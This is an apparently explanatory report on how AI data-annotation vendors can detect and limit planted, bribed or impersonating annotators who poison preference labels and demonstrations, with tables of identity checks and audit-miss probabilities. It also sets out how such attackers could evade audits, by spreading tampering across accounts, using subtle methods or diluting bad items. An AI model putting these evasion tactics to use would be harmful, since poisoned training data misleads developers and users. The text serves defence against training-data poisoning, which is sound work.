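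An honest annotator may also show all three signs at once, for example by buying a laptop, opening a local bank account and working at odd hours while spending a month with relatives abroad. The FBI says that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of harming legitimate employees.

Some of the advice doesn't suit annotation vendors well. E-Verify, one of the tools the FBI recommends, confirms that an employee may work in the United States, but many annotators are freelancers in other countries. The advice to share information between departments fits better. For example, the payments team might see that 12 workers share a bank account while reviewers notice that the same 12 make similar mistakes.

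### Which checks address the four routes in

| Route | Checks that help | How it can still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | Comparing a live face with the identity document; asking for several documents | A convincing imitation of the real person, or a paid stand-in |
| Rented account | Repeated face checks; device, location and payment signs | The owner appears for every check |
| Bribed worker | No identity check | The worker is exactly who they claim to be |
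| False credentials | Calls to universities and employers; supervised skill tests | The identity of a real expert, or help during a remote test |

Repeated identity checks are most useful against account renting. Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies, occasionally asks for a short face scan and sets a strict deadline. Anyone who misses it can't join new studies until they repeat the whole sign-up process. If someone in Nairobi starts work at 8 a.m. on an account rented from a person in Toronto, it is the middle of the night for the owner, who may sleep through the deadline.

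Prolific tells its customers that accounts "cannot be shared, rented, or sold". That claim is too strong, because an owner can rent out an account and keep a phone nearby, even at night, to answer identity checks. An owner who gets half of $15 an hour for doing only that has a good reason to do it.

A camera that stayed on during work would make renting out an account much less attractive, since the owner would have to sit at the computer for the whole shift. Invisible Technologies, another company that supplies AI training data, runs a platform for workers called Meridial. Meridial's *Privacy Policy* permits the company to check a worker's identity and presence through the camera during tasks, including by tracking their eyes. This goes well beyond the periodic checks that noyb is challenging at Outlier.

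To detect false credentials, Outlier relies partly on skill screenings, which workers can start themselves to unlock new projects. A bribed expert would pass these screenings. Screen monitoring might catch an expert who kept the briber's instructions open in another tab, but not one who read them on a phone.

### Choosing workers and items at random

Some controls also work against bribed workers, because they limit what any worker can do. Random assignment, for example, stops planted workers from seeking out the client they want to harm. Outlier has instead let more workers choose their tasks since April 2025, when Scale AI began extending its Marketplace to them, partly in response to worker feedback. Taking that choice away would be unpopular and would waste some expertise.

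A compromise would be to let workers choose the subject while software chooses the client. If Outlier had chemistry projects for two developers at the same rate of pay, a chemist could ask for chemistry and the software could pick one of the two at random. An adversary who had learned the right code name would then gain little from it. Honest chemists don't normally know who the client is, so they would lose little. But some would have to learn new instructions more often, and either someone would pay them for that time or it would go unpaid.

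Random assignment matters within a project too. Suppose 2 per cent of a project's comparisons concern safety. An annotator who answers 200 random comparisons a week will see about four of them. An annotator who can skip freely, and who looks through 2,000 comparisons but answers only 200, will see about 40. A limit on skipping would prevent this, but it would push honest people to answer questions they don't understand. Recording skips and investigating unusual patterns would be a better compromise, though it takes staff time.

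Vendors could also divide each batch among all qualified workers rather than award tasks to whoever is online first. In the earlier example of a batch that arrived late on a Sunday, ten planted workers made up a sixth of the 60 people available. If the vendor divided that batch among all 600 qualified workers and gave each a day to respond, the planted workers would receive a sixtieth of it. The client would have to wait an extra day, and some workers would not respond.

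### A limit on each worker's share

In the pool of 600, ten planted workers who each produced three times the normal output did 4.8 per cent of the work. If honest workers average 13 hours a week and the vendor limits everyone to 20, the planted workers can do at most 2.5 per cent. The limit may make the client wait longer, and reliable workers who want full-time hours would earn less.

For small expert datasets, limiting the number of items each person writes works better than limiting their hours. For a dataset of 874 tasks, the size of the one in Mercor's first experiment, a limit of four tasks per person (just under 0.5 per cent) would require at least 219 experts. If each needs five hours of paid training at $75 an hour, training them would cost about $82,000, compared with $19,000 for a team of 50. Quality might also suffer, because people often get better at a task after their first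 four attempts.

Like random assignment, a cap applies to accounts rather than people, so an organiser with 40 accounts gets 40 allowances. Identity checks therefore still matter, even for controls that treat every worker alike.

### Comparing groups that different people recruited

To guard against an organiser who controls several votes on the same item, a client can send some items to two groups hired by different vendors and compare their answers. Doing this for 10 per cent of its preference labels raises the client's labelling bill by about 10 per cent. The client also has to explain the project to a second vendor, and the instructions could leak from there too.

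Comparing group averages may reveal little. Suppose honest annotators split evenly on a certain kind of close comparison, while planted workers, who cast 4.8 per cent of the votes in one group, always choose the same side. That side would get 52.4 per cent of the vote in their group and 50 per cent in the other. The client would need each group to judge at least 3,500 such items to distinguish a gap this small from chance.

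Comparing individual workers is much more powerful. A planted worker who chose the favoured side 100 times out of 100 would stand out, but one who chose it 60 times would be harder to spot, because about 17 of the 590 honest workers would reach 60 by chance. The client would also have to guess which bias to test for. It could check whether a worker always preferred answers that flattered a particular government, but it couldn't check for every bias an adversary might choose.

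For demonstrations, the second vendor's experts could instead review the first vendor's work, so a corrupt manager at one vendor could not choose who reviewed an accomplice's items.

### Separating recruitment from assignment

The manager of Mercor's Anthropic account could reportedly bring in his father, give him most of a project and arrange his pay. If one person had approved new workers, another had assigned them to clients and a third had approved payments, he would have needed two colleagues to cooperate or fail to notice.

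This control would do little against a bribed annotator who had joined honestly, but it makes a corrupt manager much less useful to an attacker. A manager who could recruit ten accomplices but not assign them to projects would have to rely on chance to get them onto the right one.

The main drawback is delay. A manager who needs a computer scientist by Monday may know the right person, and sending that recruit into a general pool could leave the project short-staffed. Small vendors also have few people to divide the jobs among. A workable exception would let managers recommend people they know if someone else approved the assignment and the client audited more of those recruits' work.

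### Records that link each item to its worker

To let a client remove a corrupt annotator's work, the vendor should record the account, the time, the device, the reviewer and any later edits for each item, and give the client a code that identifies the worker. When three annotators vote on an item, the vendor needs to keep all three answers as well as the majority answer. Otherwise the client can't tell which items a planted worker's vote decided.

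The device matters because a rented account may have several users. If Victor used a Canadian account one month and its owner used it the next, recording work by account alone would mix their work together.

The records are cheap to store, but they are a form of surveillance, and a thief could use them to find workers to bribe. Replacing names with codes reduces the personal data the client holds, although the vendor must keep the key that links each code to a worker. Keeping the records also conflicts with privacy rules that limit how long a company may hold personal data. Scale AI has a two-year limit on keeping face measurements, and a client could still be using the same demonstrations to train new models after that. The client could still delete a suspect's items by the worker's code, but the vendor might no longer be able to check whether a new applicant was the same person.

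### How many tampered items an audit would miss

Records are more useful if someone regularly checks the work. Suppose an independent auditor examines a random 10 per cent of items and recognises half of the tampered ones in that sample. Each tampered item then has a 5 per cent chance (0.1 × 0.5) of exposing the worker, so the chance that *n* tampered items all go undetected is 0.95ⁿ, or 36 per cent for 20 items and 0.6 per cent for 100.

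The calculation assumes that the worker can't predict which items the auditor will pick, that the auditor is honest, and that each tampered item is equally likely to escape notice, regardless of the others. It also assumes that one discovery is enough for the vendor to act, which is unrealistic because honest annotators make mistakes too. The table also includes a case where the vendor waits for three discoveries, and one where the tampering is so subtle that the auditor recognises only one tampered item in twenty.

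| Tampered items | One discovery is enough | Three discoveries needed | Subtle tampering, one discovery is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 92% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 12% | 61% |
| 250 | less than 0.001% | 0.03% | 29% |

Subtle tampering could escape detection more often than the last column suggests, because an auditor who misses one example will often miss the next for the same reason. Suppose half of all tampering methods are obvious to the auditor and the other half are invisible. The auditor still catches half of tampered items on average, but an adversary who happens to use an invisible method can submit any number of bad items without being caught. The chance of submitting 100 undetected is then about 50 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent. Using auditors with different backgrounds would help, as would planting known examples of tampering to measure how many each auditor finds.

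Annotators can also hide tampering among honest work. If they tamper with one item in ten, they will have submitted 1,000 items by the time 100 are bad. The auditor will have examined about 100 of the 1,000 and marked about five as wrong. A vendor could easily mistake that for the record of a good worker who sometimes rushes.

Auditing is still cheap for what it offers. In the project that produces 2,000 demonstrations a week, writing them at four hours each and $75 an hour costs $600,000 a week. Spending half an hour checking each of 10 per cent of them, at the same hourly rate, would add $7,500, or 1.25 per cent. Two-hour checks, which would let the auditor look up every factual claim, would add $30,000, or 5 per cent. The slower check is probably better value, since ordinary review is likely to catch obvious tampering anyway.

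An adversary could respond by spreading the tampering across more annotators. One annotator who submitted 250 tampered items would almost certainly be caught under the original assumptions. If 25 annotators submitted ten each, about 15 of them would escape detection, and about 150 tampered items would remain after the client deleted everything from the ten who were caught. The vendor would then need to find out who recruited those ten, where their pay went and who approved their work, and recheck every item from accounts with the same connections.
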